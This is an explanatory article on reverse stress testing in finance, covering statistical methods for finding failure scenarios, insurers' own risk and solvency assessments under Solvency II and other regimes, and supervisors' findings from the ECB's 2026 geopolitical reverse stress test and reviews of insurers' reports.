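The solution here gives each failing year 24 times its old weight and each other year about 5% less. The relative entropy is 0.11, but it is only 0.05 if the factors follow the t distribution, because the bank is then closer to failure to begin with. The analyst can use the new weights to recalculate anything else in the simulation, such as the average change in interest rates, without running it again.

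If the analyst instead asks for an average loss of £5m under the normal model, the whole bell curve shifts until its centre is the most likely breaking scenario. The relative entropy is then half the squared distance, or 4.1. In 2013, Breuer and Csiszár studied the converse problem of finding the distribution with the worst expected loss within a limit on relative entropy.

If losses follow a t distribution, no reweighting that raises the average loss to £5m has the smallest relative entropy. A tiny extra weight on astronomically large losses raises the average while adding almost nothing to relative entropy, so there is always another reweighting that reaches £5m with less. A finite simulation will still produce an answer, but it will depend on the few largest losses drawn. The chi-squared divergence, which penalises large increases in weight more heavily, avoids this problem as long as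 the loss has a finite variance. *Stress Testing with f-divergences* (Makam, Millossovich and Tsanakas, 2026) covers both measures within a wider family, for forward and reverse tests.

Kroell, Pesenti and Jaimungal (2023), in *Stressing Dynamic Loss Models*, extend the approach to insurance claims that arrive over time. They start with a model in which claims arrive at a constant average rate and their sizes follow a fixed distribution. They raise a measure of the total at the end of the period, such as value-at-risk, and find the process closest to the starting model that produces the higher value. In the new process, the frequency and size of claims depend on the date and on the total so far. An insurer that assumed the same percentage increase in claims all year would therefore be using a less plausible path than necessary. The paper's illustrations use simulated claims, so they don't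 test whether real disasters unfold this way.

The drawback of reweighting is that a board can't easily discuss 100,000 weights. Hurlin and colleagues similarly object that such methods reveal less about identifiable economic causes.

### Scenarios worse than any on record

Deo (2026), in *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations*, stretches ordinary observations by multiplying the largest factor in each by a number s greater than 1 and the smaller factors by less. If s is 2, an observation of (9, 1) becomes about (18, 1.2). The analyst keeps the stretched observations that cause a loss above the threshold. Deo uses large-deviations theory, the mathematics of how rare events most probably happen, to prove that for very large losses the stretching preserves the most likely combinations of factors.

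Deo tested this on a simulated reinsurance market with 10 sources of loss and 30 firms. The threshold was a loss that the market exceeds only 0.1% of the time, so a sample of 1,000 observations would contain about one. The stretched samples closely matched the true distribution of such losses. Deo compared them with a Gaussian copula, which assumes that the sources of loss depend on each other as they would in a normal distribution. Even with the correct distribution for each source, the copula produced no losses above the threshold in 100,000 draws, while a correct model would have produced about 100. The new method also did better in simulated networks of 30 banks that owed each other money.

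The results are impressive, but they come from simulations that satisfied the theory's assumptions. The theory requires factors that cannot be negative and whose tails are lighter than those of a t distribution, so it does not cover the heavy-tailed version of the invented bank. Deo did not test the method on real losses.

Sparviero and Viola use five years of market data, though they start from a shock to one asset class. They estimate how the other markets would move by fitting a normal distribution, by averaging similar past days and adding random variation, or by drawing only from those past days. In one experiment, European government bonds fell by 11% over 58 trading days, as in the autumn of 2022. In the middle scenario, European shares rose by 12% and American shares by 11%. The worst 5% of outcomes were more severe than usual, with American shares down at least 34%.

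Share prices actually fell in both markets between August and October 2022. One reason for the mismatch may be that a fall of 11% over 58 days is only 0.2% a day, which is too small to count as a crisis day. Sparviero and Viola suggest using weekly or longer blocks, which might help, but the relationship between shares and bonds can also change sign. An insurer that relied on the middle scenario would expect gains on its shares to offset some of its losses on bonds.

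In a second experiment, with European shares down 30%, drawing only from similar past days gave a suspiciously narrow range of outcomes because it kept reusing the same few days. Sparviero and Viola prefer the middle method, which adds random variation around the average.

### Whole banks

A bank's capital ratio is a more complicated function of the risk factors than a currency portfolio's loss. Hurlin and colleagues model this relationship for loans to companies, using economic factors and an index of geopolitical risk based on newspaper coverage of wars, threats and terrorism. Each scenario changes the odds of default in every industry, the share of each loan that the bank loses in a default, and finally the bank's CET1 ratio.

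Two parts of this chain are strongly non-linear. First, the model adds the effects of the shocks to the logarithm of the odds of default. For a borrower with a 1% chance of default, a shock of one unit raises that chance to 2.7%, two units to 6.9% and three to 17%. Second, riskier loans raise the bank's risk-weighted assets, so the ratio falls faster than capital does. A loss of £1.8m lowers the invented bank's ratio by 3 percentage points, but a loss of £1.2m is enough if its risk-weighted assets also grow by a tenth.

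The analyst can also fix the geopolitical index at several levels and ask what economic conditions would lead to failure at each one. That should help a board see whether a moderate conflict would be enough. But Hurlin and colleagues do not apply the framework to any data or portfolio, so it has not yet produced findings about any bank.

Earlier work on whole banks had already faced the problem of too many factors. In 2011 Grundke showed how to run a reverse test on a model built up from individual exposures. In 2018 Grundke and Pliszka designed one for a bank exposed to credit and interest rate risk, much like the invented bank. They used principal components, which replace many related factors with a few combinations that explain most of their movement. Twenty interest rates, for example, might reduce to their general level and the gap between long and short rates. Grundke and Pliszka warned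 that scarce data still left the results open to considerable error.

Principal components can also discard the factor that matters most. From September 2011 to January 2015, the Swiss central bank kept the euro from falling below 1.20 francs. An analyst using data from 2014 might have dropped this exchange rate because it barely moved. When the central bank removed the limit, the euro lost more than 10% against the franc in a day.

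Searching for failures without shortcuts can take too many calculations. Trying every combination of ten values per factor takes 100 calculations for two factors and 10 billion for ten. Random simulation avoids trying every combination but needs many runs to find rare failures. If each run of a bank's full model takes a minute and has a 0.2% chance of producing a failure, collecting 1,000 failures takes almost a year. A search that follows the slope of the loss is faster, but if it has to estimate the slope by trial, it needs an extra run for every factor at every step.

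Complicated statistical models also require more computation. With four currencies and a loss, there are 480 ways to arrange the pairs in a vine copula. Zhou and Nolde's largest portfolio has 18 currencies and more than 10⁵⁷ possible arrangements, so they built one layer by layer instead of comparing them all. They then searched for the most likely scenario from ten sets of starting values, with 4,000 rounds each.

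Glasserman and colleagues suggest screening scenarios with a simplified model and running the full model only on the most promising. Another option is to run a large set of scenarios forward and study those that do the most damage. *Stress Testing with Multiple Scenarios* (Aikman, Angotti and Budnik, 2024) takes this approach with a model of the euro area's economies and banks to find the weakest points of each bank and of the whole system. This approach can reveal dangerous scenarios that a search for one best answer would miss, but only if the initial set includes them.

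### Choosing a method

| Problem | Suitable method | What it needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally heavy tails, linear loss | Exact formula with a t distribution | Covariances and degrees of freedom | Wrong tails give the wrong probability |
| Skewed factors | Depth sets | A joint distribution | Hard to compute with many factors |
| Several ways to fail | Search from many starting points | A loss model that runs quickly | Missing a separate group of scenarios |
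| Many past losses beyond the threshold | Empirical likelihood | A long record, usually daily | Averaging opposite kinds of loss |
| Factors that behave very differently | Vine copulas | Thousands of observations | Many modelling choices |
| Effects on the whole range of outcomes | Reweighting | A large simulation | Dependence on a few extreme losses |
| No past losses that large | Stretching observations | Non-negative factors with fairly light tails | Little evidence outside simulations |
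| A shock to one market | Conditional time series | Several years of returns | Relationships that change in a crisis |
| Dozens of factors | Principal components or a simplified model | Computing time for a final check | Dropping the factor that matters |

All of these methods search only the factors and losses already in the model. The invented bank's formula has no variable for withdrawals, so it can't produce a run whatever tails the analyst chooses. An analyst who adds withdrawals must also specify how large they tend to be and how they move with interest rates, and a bank that has never had a run has no data on this. A geopolitical index has a similar limit, since a high value doesn't show which border will close or which borrowers will lose their customers.

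The probabilities also leave out failures that the search could not have found. Suppose the invented bank has an additional 1% chance each year of failing through a run or a fraud. Its total chance of failure is then about 1.2% under the normal distribution and 1.8% under the t distribution, and in both cases most of that risk comes from runs and fraud.

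## Carrying out an insurer's own risk and solvency assessment

Most European insurers calculate their Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR) with the standard formula, which is the same for all of them. Like any model, it leaves out some risks. In its ORSA, an insurer has to look for those risks, judge how much capital it needs and use the answer in running the business.

### What Article 45 requires

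The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates insurance supervision in the EU, reproduces Article 45 of the Solvency II directive in *Own risk and solvency assessment*. Every insurer must assess at least:

- its overall solvency needs, given its particular risks, its approved limits on risk and its business strategy;
- whether it continuously meets its capital requirements and the rules on technical provisions, the money it sets aside for future claims;
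- how far its risks depart from the assumptions behind its SCR.

Some insurers use adjustments that let them discount their liabilities at a higher rate, which makes the liabilities smaller. They must check their compliance both with and without these adjustments.

The ORSA does not set a capital requirement. If an insurer with an SCR of £100m concludes that it needs £125m, its legal minimum stays at £100m. But supervisors can demand extra capital from an insurer whose risks differ significantly from the SCR's assumptions. The ORSA has to examine whether they do, so a candid one can give supervisors grounds to demand more capital, which costs the insurer money.

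Article 45 gives little detail on method. EIOPA supplied much of it in guidelines, which it published with explanations in *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017* (2015). Insurers objected that EU law did not require the stress tests and documents in the draft guidelines. EIOPA replied that an insurer can't plan for the future without analysing scenarios, including highly unfavourable ones.

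### One year's cycle

The board first approves an ORSA policy, which sets out the methods, the frequency of stress tests and reverse stress tests, and the events that would trigger an extra assessment. Managers then draft a business plan, and staff from across the insurer list the material risks to the plan, including those the insurer cannot quantify, such as damage to its reputation. For each risk, the insurer decides whether to hold capital against it, reduce it, or do both.

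The insurer then compares its risks with the assumptions behind the SCR. This comparison can be qualitative unless the difference looks significant. The insurer also projects its own funds and capital needs over the period of the plan, then stress tests the projection. Its actuaries advise on whether the technical provisions will continue to meet the rules. If the insurer counts on raising capital in a crisis, EIOPA expects it to take into account that other insurers may be trying to do the same.

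The board challenges the results and decides what to change. Afterwards the insurer informs the relevant staff and sends its supervisor a report, normally within two weeks of finishing the assessment. Article 306 of the EU's 2015 delegated regulation, *Own-risk and solvency assessment supervisory report*, requires the report to include the results, the conclusions, the main assumptions, and a comparison of the insurer's own funds with its regulatory requirements and its own view of its solvency needs.

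EIOPA expects an insurer to consider major decisions through the ORSA before taking them. If the board approves the business plan in October and first sees the ORSA in December, the ORSA can have very little influence on the plan.

An insurer must also repeat the assessment without delay after a significant change in its risks. EIOPA's examples include starting a new line of business, transferring a portfolio of policies, and making major changes to reinsurance or investments. If an insurer is still considering a decision, it may be enough to work out how that decision would change the last assessment.

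Insurers can find it harder to judge whether an outside event calls for an extra ORSA. During the COVID-19 pandemic, EIOPA proposed that insurers run one if the pandemic had materially changed their risks, particularly if their regular ORSA had not taken it into account. In its reply, the Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE, 2021) asked for clearer guidance on how to assess the regular ORSA for this purpose. An insurer can reduce this uncertainty by choosing triggers in advance, such as a fall of 20 percentage points in its solvency ratio.

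### Why the view must be the insurer's own

The standard formula applies the same percentages to every insurer's motor business, whether it insures vans in one city or family cars across a country. The result may be about right for an average insurer but badly wrong for a particular one. Solvency II (*Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2009) therefore requires insurers to manage risks that the SCR covers only partly or not at all.

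The board has to form its own view even when the SCR figure is comfortable. EIOPA says that an insurer can't simply assume that regulatory requirements are adequate for its business. The board has to understand the SCR formula's assumptions, compare them with what it knows about the insurer, and challenge them where they don't fit.

Two hypothetical insurers in the July 2026 note by the IAIS show how misleading a current solvency ratio can be. A life insurer has a ratio of 145%, below its target of 160%, while a property and motor insurer has 180%, above its target of 150%. The life insurer would still have 120% after an interest rate shock, but the property and motor insurer would have only 90% after a shock to its claims, because it is exposed to extreme weather and has limited reinsurance. The two shocks may not be equally likely, so these results don't prove that the life insurer is safer,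 but they give the property and motor insurer's board good reason to look beyond its current ratio.

If the gap between the formula and the insurer's risks is significant, EIOPA expects the insurer to consider how to address it. The insurer can reduce the risk, apply to replace some of the formula's parameters with its own, or develop an internal model, which is its own method of calculating all or part of the SCR.

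### A worked example

A motor insurer that uses the standard formula might have own funds of £150m and an SCR of £100m. Its cover, which is its own funds divided by its SCR, would be 150%.

The insurer owes £250m for accidents that have already happened, which it expects to pay in four years on average. If the cost of repairs and medical care rises by 2.5 percentage points a year more than expected, it will owe about 10% more, or £25m. It can't pass this on to customers because they have already paid for those policies. Suppose the insurer considers such inflation a 1-in-200 event, like the losses the SCR is meant to cover, and finds that the formula doesn't account for it. It then assesses its capital needs at £125m, and its cover falls to 120%.

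Simply adding the £25m assumes that high inflation would coincide with the insurer's other severe losses. If inflation were unrelated to them and all the losses followed a bell curve, the total would be √(100² + 25²), or £103m, and cover would be 146%. The insurer keeps the simple sum because inflation would also raise the cost of new accidents, so the £25m loss would probably coincide with losses from premiums that turn out too low, a risk the SCR already includes.

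The insurer plans to grow by 10% a year. It expects to earn £15m a year and pay £10m of it in dividends, so its own funds rise by £5m a year. The SCR, the unpaid claims and the allowance for inflation all grow with the business.

| End of year | Own funds (£m) | SCR (£m) | Own view of needs (£m) | Cover of SCR | Cover on own view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 150 | 100 | 125 | 150% | 120% |
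| 1 | 155 | 110 | 138 | 141% | 113% |
| 2 | 160 | 121 | 151 | 132% | 106% |
| 3 | 165 | 133 | 166 | 124% | 99% |

After three years the insurer still covers its SCR easily, but by its own estimate it is slightly short of capital. The shortfall arises even if everything goes to plan, because the business grows faster than its own funds.

For the reverse stress test, the board defines failure as own funds below the SCR. This would be too mild for many insurers, but the brokers who bring in most of this company's customers would stop recommending it if that happened. Supervisors might act even sooner, because EIOPA wants them to do so if they see a risk that an insurer will breach its SCR within three months.

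A loss of £50m would make the insurer fail now, but by the end of year 3 a loss of £32m would be enough. Each extra percentage point of annual inflation costs about 4% of unpaid claims, which is £10m now and £13.3m by then. Inflation would therefore have to run 5 points above expectations to cause failure today, but only 2.4 points above at the end of year 3, or 1.5 points if a reinsurer also failed to pay £12m.

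Suppose the board wants cover of at least 110% on its own view. It looks at three changes to the plan: paying no dividends, growing by 5% a year (which would reduce profits by £1m a year), and paying £2m a year for reinsurance that covers half of the extra inflation cost. The table shows the position at the end of year 3.

| Plan | Own funds (£m) | Cover of SCR | Cover on own view | Extra inflation that causes failure (points) |
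|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 165 | 124% | 99% | 2.4 |
| No dividends | 195 | 147% | 117% | 4.7 |
| Slower growth | 162 | 140% | 112% | 4.0 |
| Reinsurance | 159 | 119% | 106% | 3.9 |

The reinsurance reduces cover of the SCR because it costs money and doesn't lower the requirement, since the formula leaves out the risk it protects against. A board that looked only at the regulatory ratio would reject it, even though it makes the insurer safer. However, the reinsurance alone doesn't meet the board's target.

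Slower growth looks like the best choice, since it meets the target and lets the owners keep their dividends. A director should also ask how the insurer planned to grow by 10% a year. If it meant to undercut its competitors, the forecast profit of £15m was probably too high.

### The use test and evidence of use

Solvency II's "use test" requires an insurer with an internal model to demonstrate that it uses the model widely and that the model plays an important role in its governance, including its decisions and its ORSA (Article 120, reproduced in EIOPA's *Use test*). People in insurance sometimes use the term more broadly, for any demand that a firm act on its risk analysis. The motor insurer uses the standard formula, so the Solvency II test doesn't apply to it.

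The detailed conditions are in Article 226 of the delegated regulation, reproduced in EIOPA's *Support of decision-making and integration with risk management*. Among other things, the board must regularly discuss the model and its results, and the insurer must use the model to assess the effect of important decisions on its risks and profits. The insurer must also act on the model's ranking of risks where relevant. An insurer that stops meeting the standards for internal models may have to return to the standard formula, which can mean a much higher SCR.

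Article 45 separately requires every insurer to take its ORSA into account in its strategic decisions on an ongoing basis. Under EIOPA's guidelines, these include at least capital management, business planning and product design. An insurer could fail either duty while meeting the other. For example, it might use its internal model every day to set prices but ignore an ORSA warning about a risk outside the model. Models that an insurer uses only for its ORSA don't have to meet the standards for internal models, and a small insurer may need nothing more complex than a few simple stress tests.

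An insurer can fairly easily document that its board discussed an ORSA. EIOPA expects a record of the board's challenges and of any action plans, with their timing. In SS19/16, its supervisory statement on the ORSA, the PRA suggests a log of key decisions and a list of follow-up actions for named people. Some UK insurers also give their boards a "dashboard" of up-to-date charts and key messages, so directors can revisit earlier decisions during the year.

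Proving that the ORSA influenced a decision is harder. For the motor insurer, good evidence would be a draft plan with 10% growth, an ORSA dated before the board approved the plan, minutes in which a director objects to the 99%, and a final plan with 5% growth. The best evidence would be a later change to the sales team's targets and bonuses as well. A minute that the board "noted" the ORSA shows only that it was on the agenda.

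Even good records of changes to the business plan are limited evidence of whether the ORSA influenced it. Managers could put an absurdly high growth target in the first draft so that the ORSA appears to reduce it. A sound plan may also need no changes, so one year without any is not evidence of neglect, though several years without any while the insurer's risks were changing would be more suspicious.

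### The UK, the United States and the international standard

The PRA asks UK insurers for much the same work as EIOPA, but is more specific about reverse stress testing. It expects the ORSA report to define business failure and then describe the events that could cause it. It also asks for the results of ordinary stress tests before and after management actions, and considers a forecast of three to five years good practice. It expects insurers that use the standard formula to conclude explicitly whether the formula suits their risks. The PRA says good reports are often "not too long".

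In the United States, the states regulate insurance. Their National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted a model act on the ORSA in 2012, which became binding only as each state enacted its own version. The NAIC, as quoted by the IAIS, defines the ORSA as a confidential internal assessment of the risks in an insurer's current business plan and of whether the insurer has enough capital to support them. An insurance group can carry out the assessment for its members. The model act exempts an insurer that writes less than $500m of premiums a year if its group writes less than $1bn.

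The American definition is somewhat narrower than the EU's, which covers the risks an insurer "faces or may face". An insurer could read the American phrase "current business plan" as permission to ignore a risk that would arise only after the plan ends. The emphasis on confidentiality probably makes insurers more candid but also prevents customers and researchers from checking the work.

Under the international standard, the IAIS's Insurance Core Principle 16, supervisors should require each insurer to carry out an ORSA as part of its risk management. National supervisors fill in the details. Singapore's, for example, asks insurers to project their liquidity as well as their solvency.

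The IAIS wrote its 2026 note mainly for supervisors in developing economies that don't yet have risk-based capital rules. It suggests that these supervisors introduce the ORSA first and learn from the reports which risks matter in their market. They could then use insurers' stress tests to help decide how much capital the new rules should require for each risk.

This is a sensible way to start when data are scarce, but it gives insurers a reason to choose mild stresses if they expect the results to raise everyone's requirements. The IAIS recognises part of the problem and writes that insurers must be able to share their projections without fearing punishment, and that supervisors should use only scenarios of suitable severity.

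### What changes in January 2027

EU countries have until 29 January 2027 to write *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025) into national law, and the new rules apply from the next day. They do not bind the UK. The directive amends Article 45 to require an analysis of the economy and financial markets that covers at least interest rates, market indices, inflation, links with other financial firms, and catastrophes such as pandemics. This rule would make it hard for the motor insurer to leave out inflation, although the insurer could still underestimate the effect on its claims.

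Insurers must also assess whether they could pay what they owe on time under stress. If its supervisor asks and gives reasons, an insurer must analyse how wider financial risks could affect it and how its own activities could endanger the financial system. Insurers classed as "small and non-complex" are exempt from this last duty.

A new Article 45a requires insurers with material exposure to climate change risk to choose at least two long-term scenarios, one with global warming below 2°C and one with warming well above that, and to analyse their effects at least every three years. Small and non-complex insurers only have to assess whether their exposure is material.

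The directive amends Article 45 to require an ORSA every year, where until now it has only required one "regularly". But the European Union lets small and non-complex insurers, and some captives (insurers that cover only their owner's group), do it every two years unless their supervisor objects. Insurers with an internal model cannot qualify. A general insurer must also have premiums of no more than €100m a year and meet several other conditions, such as having premiums that exceeded claims and expenses on average over the last three years.

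A longer interval saves a small insurer a good deal of work, but it could delay a warning. If the motor insurer were small enough to qualify and grew faster than planned, its solvency cover, on its own assessment, could fall from 120% to below 106% before the next regular ORSA. It would still have to monitor its risks continuously and run an extra ORSA after a significant change, but steady growth may never involve a single change that clearly calls for one.

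Some of the guidance may be deleted at the same time. In April 2026 EIOPA (2026) proposed shortening 13 sets of Solvency II guidelines, including those on the ORSA. Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines*, estimates that about 83 of 294 guidelines would be deleted. EIOPA considers some of these redundant and others unnecessary because everyone already follows the practice they describe.

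In its reply, *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026), the AAE had no comments on the ORSA guidelines but questioned the second reason in general. It argued that supervisors may follow a practice because a guideline exists, and could gradually abandon it as staff change. The trade body Insurance Europe (2026), in a reply with the same title, welcomed simpler rules but pointed out that deleting a guideline saves insurers little if the underlying duty remains. It asked EIOPA to keep the ORSA's link to strategic decisions clear. That link seems the most important part to keep, because an insurer can comply with most of the other guidelines by producing documents.

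### Flexibility against comparability

Insurers are free to identify their own risks, which makes their ORSAs hard to compare with one another. EIOPA warns that an insurer's overall solvency needs may also not be readily comparable with its SCR, because the insurer can choose a different time horizon or confidence level and can count management actions. Article 306 still requires every report to compare the two. The motor insurer can make the comparison because it started from the SCR and added one item.

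Suppose instead that the insurer chose a different level of confidence. If its losses follow a bell curve, the same risks and own funds give very different results:

| Losses that the insurer wants to survive | Own view of needs (£m) | Cover |
|---|---|---|
| All but the worst 1 in 20 years | 80 | 188% |
| All but the worst 1 in 200 years | 125 | 120% |
| All but the worst 1 in 2,000 years | 160 | 94% |

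An insurer might have good reasons for any of these. For example, it could use the last because it wants a high credit rating. But a supervisor who compared only the final percentages would think the most cautious insurer was the weakest.

The IAIS notes that reports without a common format tend to be long and inconsistent, so reviewing them takes a lot of resources. Similarly, EIOPA found in its *Public statement on the monitoring exercise on the use of climate change* (2025) that insurers had made significant progress in using climate scenarios, but that consistency and comparability remained a challenge.

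Templates help, but they can also reduce the assessment to filling in a form. EIOPA says that filling in templates is not enough to comply. If a template has no row for claims inflation, a busy insurer may overlook that risk. According to the IAIS, some supervisors give small insurers a template at first and withdraw it as their reports improve, while others introduce one after several years.

Peru combined the two approaches in a 2024 pilot. Insurers calculated one scenario with the country's standard capital model and another with methods of their own choice. They also all tested interest rate rises and falls of one and two percentage points. Supervisors could compare the common results, and insurers could show what the standard model missed. In this first year, however, insurers mostly applied their own methods to a single type of market risk.

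A similar arrangement would suit larger markets. Every insurer could restate its own capital needs on the SCR's basis, which is a 1-in-200 loss over one year, and report the loss that would take it to its failure point. The rest of the ORSA could take whatever form the insurer's board finds useful. The failure points would still differ, but a supervisor could see at once that the motor insurer's plan reduces the loss the insurer can survive from £50m to £32m.

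## What supervisors found when they checked the work

The ECB published the results of its geopolitical reverse stress test on 31 July 2026. It found that the 110 banks could design scenarios that suited their own risks, but that some calculated the damage badly. Supervisors in several places have also reviewed insurers' ORSAs and found more basic faults.

### The target and the ban on new government support

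The ECB set a target fall of at least 3 percentage points in each bank's CET1 ratio, based on past crises. Over the previous 15 to 20 years, the median fall among EU banking sectors that lost capital in a given year was about 2.25 to 2.5 points, so the target is somewhat worse than a typical bad year. About a fifth of the banks chose a larger fall.

The ECB did not let banks assume government support beyond what governments had already approved, because it thinks prudent managers shouldn't count on a rescue. The ban also keeps the scenarios believable, since a bank that assumed new state guarantees for its loans would need a deeper recession to reach the target. Banks could still assume that central banks would change interest rates.

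### Scenarios of very different severity

A bank could name up to five events that set off its scenario. Besides a conflict in the Middle East, banks often chose an escalation of the war in Ukraine, disruption to trade between China and the United States, or tensions in the Taiwan Strait. Some scenarios were ordinary recessions and others combined recession with high inflation. Interest rates rose in some and fell in others. The ECB took this variety as a sign that the exercise was useful, since a single scenario would have hidden how much the banks' weak points differ.

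*Crisis?* (Pielichata, 2026), a Risk.net article published in June, reported that some banks had focused mainly on tariffs, and its headline said that the test "failed to see Strait". This criticism is only partly fair, because the ECB had asked each bank for the scenario most relevant to its own business, not the most likely one. A bank that lends to exporters could reasonably choose tariffs. The choice would be harder to defend if the bank made it because it already had a model for tariffs.

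The ECB found a related fault at some banks, where the simulated losses had no clear connection with the loans most exposed to geopolitical trouble. In a few submissions, the figures moved in unexpected directions. For example, loan losses fell.

The ECB compared each bank's assumptions about GDP, inflation, unemployment and property prices with the historical record, and found that the size of the shocks also varied a great deal. An extreme shock may mean that the bank is safe or that its model is insensitive.

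The scenario alone can't show which it is, but the bank's past losses can help. Here are two invented banks whose models produce the same result. The figures assume that losses rise in proportion to the fall in GDP.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in GDP that costs 3 points, according to the model | 12% | 12% |
| Cost of a 5% fall in GDP, according to the model (points) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
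| Actual cost when GDP last fell by 5% (points) | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Fall in GDP that costs 3 points, judging by that recession | 12.5% | 6% |

Bank A looks safe. Bank B's model gives only half the loss the bank suffered in a real recession, so the bank could lose 3 points in a much more ordinary downturn. One recession is weak evidence, particularly if the bank has changed its lending since, but it is enough to justify questions.

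Past data can also mislead in the other direction. In 2020 output fell sharply across Europe, yet few borrowers defaulted, partly because governments guaranteed loans and subsidised wages. A model fitted to that year could link a very large fall in GDP with small losses. A bank using that model would implicitly assume government support while formally obeying the ECB's ban.

Some banks also seemed too optimistic about growth. They assumed they could keep expanding during the crisis, so that income from new loans would offset part of the damage. Like an insensitive model, this assumption makes a bank look safer because it takes a bigger shock to reach the target. The ECB did not say how many of the banks with extreme scenarios were safe and how many had poor models or overly optimistic assumptions.

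### Little strain on liquidity

The liquidity coverage ratio compares a bank's cash and easily sold assets with the net cash it would lose in 30 days of stress under standard assumptions, and the minimum is 100%. Over the year of the scenario, the median bank's ratio fell only from 186% to 163%, and the middle half of the banks ended between 150% and 185%. Liquidity was tighter in foreign currencies, where some banks' ratios fell below 100%.

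A small fall could be right, because most banks would still be well above their capital requirements after losing 3 points, so their depositors might stay. But several banks projected no meaningful strain on liquidity, despite wars, sanctions and a large loss of capital. A ratio of 163% also offers less protection than it seems to. The bank runs out of liquid assets if its net outflows are 63% higher than the standard assumptions, and depositors who have just read about its losses may well withdraw more than those assumptions allow for.

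Of the 110 banks, 86 listed cyberattacks among the disruptions their scenario could cause, and 57 ranked them first. Those answers should have made the banks more cautious, because an attack that locked customers out of their accounts for several days would give many of them a reason to move their money afterwards. The ECB's capital target did not cover operational losses, so a bank could describe a serious attack without estimating its cost.

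### When many banks plan the same response

The ECB also asked banks what they would do if their scenario came true. Many gave the same answers: 59% would suspend dividends or cut other distributions to investors, 50% would reduce or stop new business, 40% would sell loan portfolios or other assets, and 22% would raise new capital. The ECB considered most of these actions reasonable for a single bank, but in some cases too optimistic if many banks took them at once.

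Asset sales are the clearest example. If 40% of the banks want to sell, there would be about 44 large sellers, and many of the usual buyers would be other banks that also want to sell. Suppose the invented bank from earlier sections has lost £1.8m, which reduces its capital from £8m to £6.2m and its capital ratio from 13.3% to 10.3%. It then sells a third of its loans, valued at £20m in its accounts, which cuts its risk-weighted assets from £60m to £40m.

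| Price for each £1 of loans | Loss on the sale (£m) | Capital left (£m) | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | 0 | 6.2 | 10.3% |
| 95p | 1 | 5.2 | 13.0% |
| 90p | 2 | 4.2 | 10.5% |
| 85p | 3 | 3.2 | 8.0% |

At 95p the sale reverses most of the fall in the ratio, but at 90p it reverses almost none of it. At 85p it leaves the bank right at its 8% requirement, much worse off than if it had kept the loans. The bank also loses a third of its interest income from lending. A plan that assumes 95p therefore depends on how many other banks are selling that month.

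Stopping new business causes trouble in a different way. A company whose bank refuses to renew its loan can normally borrow from another. If half the banks have stopped lending, the company may find no lender and default, and its existing lenders then take losses that none of them included in their scenarios.

Dividend cuts are more reliable, because a bank keeps the money whatever its competitors do. Investors may even be less likely to single out one bank as weak if many cut at once. But 22% of the banks hope to sell new shares to these same investors, who may be less willing to buy after losing their dividends. The ECB found that some banks had planned dividend cuts without understanding well how investors would react.

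Other plans had weaknesses that didn't depend on competitors. Some banks expected to raise capital in terrible markets or sell loans at optimistic prices. Others relied on actions outside their approved internal plans, so perhaps nobody had properly checked whether those actions would work. The most common action, at 74%, was to strengthen IT systems and recovery from cyberattacks. A bank can do this in any market conditions, but it won't replace capital the bank has already lost.

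Insurers can also get in each other's way by trying to sell similar assets at the same time. In the PRA's 2022 stress test of insurers, life insurers said they would look to sell £8–9 billion of assets rated below investment grade to protect their solvency, according to a summary by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton. They would be selling these assets when a crisis had made investors wary of them.

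This fault is partly excusable, because a firm that plans alone can't know how many others have the same plan. Euro area banks no longer have that excuse, since the ECB has published the percentages. A bank that still plans to sell loans in next year's test could at least show the result if the loans sold at a much lower price.

### Limited consequences for the banks

Supervisors will discuss the weaknesses with each bank. They may also take poor work into account when they assess a bank's governance in their regular review. This could raise the bank's Pillar 2 requirement, the binding extra capital that supervisors set for each bank. The exercise will not change Pillar 2 guidance, a further amount that supervisors expect a bank to hold but do not require.

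A bank's capital requirement can therefore rise because its analysis is poor, but not because its scenario is severe. The FSA made much the same choice in 2011. However, a bank's managers may doubt that weak modelling alone would raise their requirement, and investors can't add pressure because the ECB did not name the banks whose work fell short.

### What insurers say and what their reports contain

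Insurance supervisors have mostly checked ORSAs by sending out questionnaires and by reading the reports, and the two methods can give sharply different results. Sweden's supervisor, Finansinspektionen, used both. It sent questions to 31 insurers, visited three of them, and examined ORSA reports, as it describes in *Insurance Undertakings' Own Risk and Solvency Assessments* (2019).

All 31 insurers said they had assessed their capital needs on the basis of their own risks. Finansinspektionen concluded from their reports that many had started from the standard formula instead. Seven of the 31 gave exactly the same figure for their own needs as for their SCR, which is unlikely to have happened by chance in so many cases. Only two used a different time period or calibration method from the formula's.

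Many other insurers put their needs at a round percentage of the SCR, such as 120%, and rarely showed how they had calculated it. The motor insurer in the previous section had a similar figure, 125%, but reached it by identifying a risk that the formula left out and estimating its cost. A reviewer who saw only the two percentages couldn't tell which one came from a careful assessment and which was a guess.

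Formal controls did not prevent these faults. All 31 insurers had a board-approved ORSA policy, and at 27 an internal function such as internal audit had reviewed the process. Yet Finansinspektionen often could not tell from the reports and board minutes what the directors had contributed. Eleven insurers had outsourced some or all of the work. Swedish law allows this, but outsourcing makes it easier for directors to sign an assessment they don't understand.

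The Gibraltar Financial Services Commission reviewed the reports that its insurers had submitted by the end of 2015, just before Solvency II took effect. Its *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) Feedback Document* (2016) reports that most firms struggled with the concept of reverse stress testing. Many wrote that they could not envisage a scenario in which they failed, or that the standard formula was a suitable measure. The formula is no substitute for a reverse stress test because it does not identify what would put a particular insurer out of business.

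Most of the firms also defined failure as the loss of all their capital, which may be why they found it so hard to imagine. The motor insurer would lose its brokers after a £50m loss, which could result from claims inflation 5 points above expectations. If its board defined failure as losing all £150m of own funds, inflation would have to be about 15 points above expectations. A director could sincerely call that unimaginable without ever having considered the much milder case that would close the business. A few firms in Gibraltar did better and asked at what point they would have to stop writing policies or look for a buyer.

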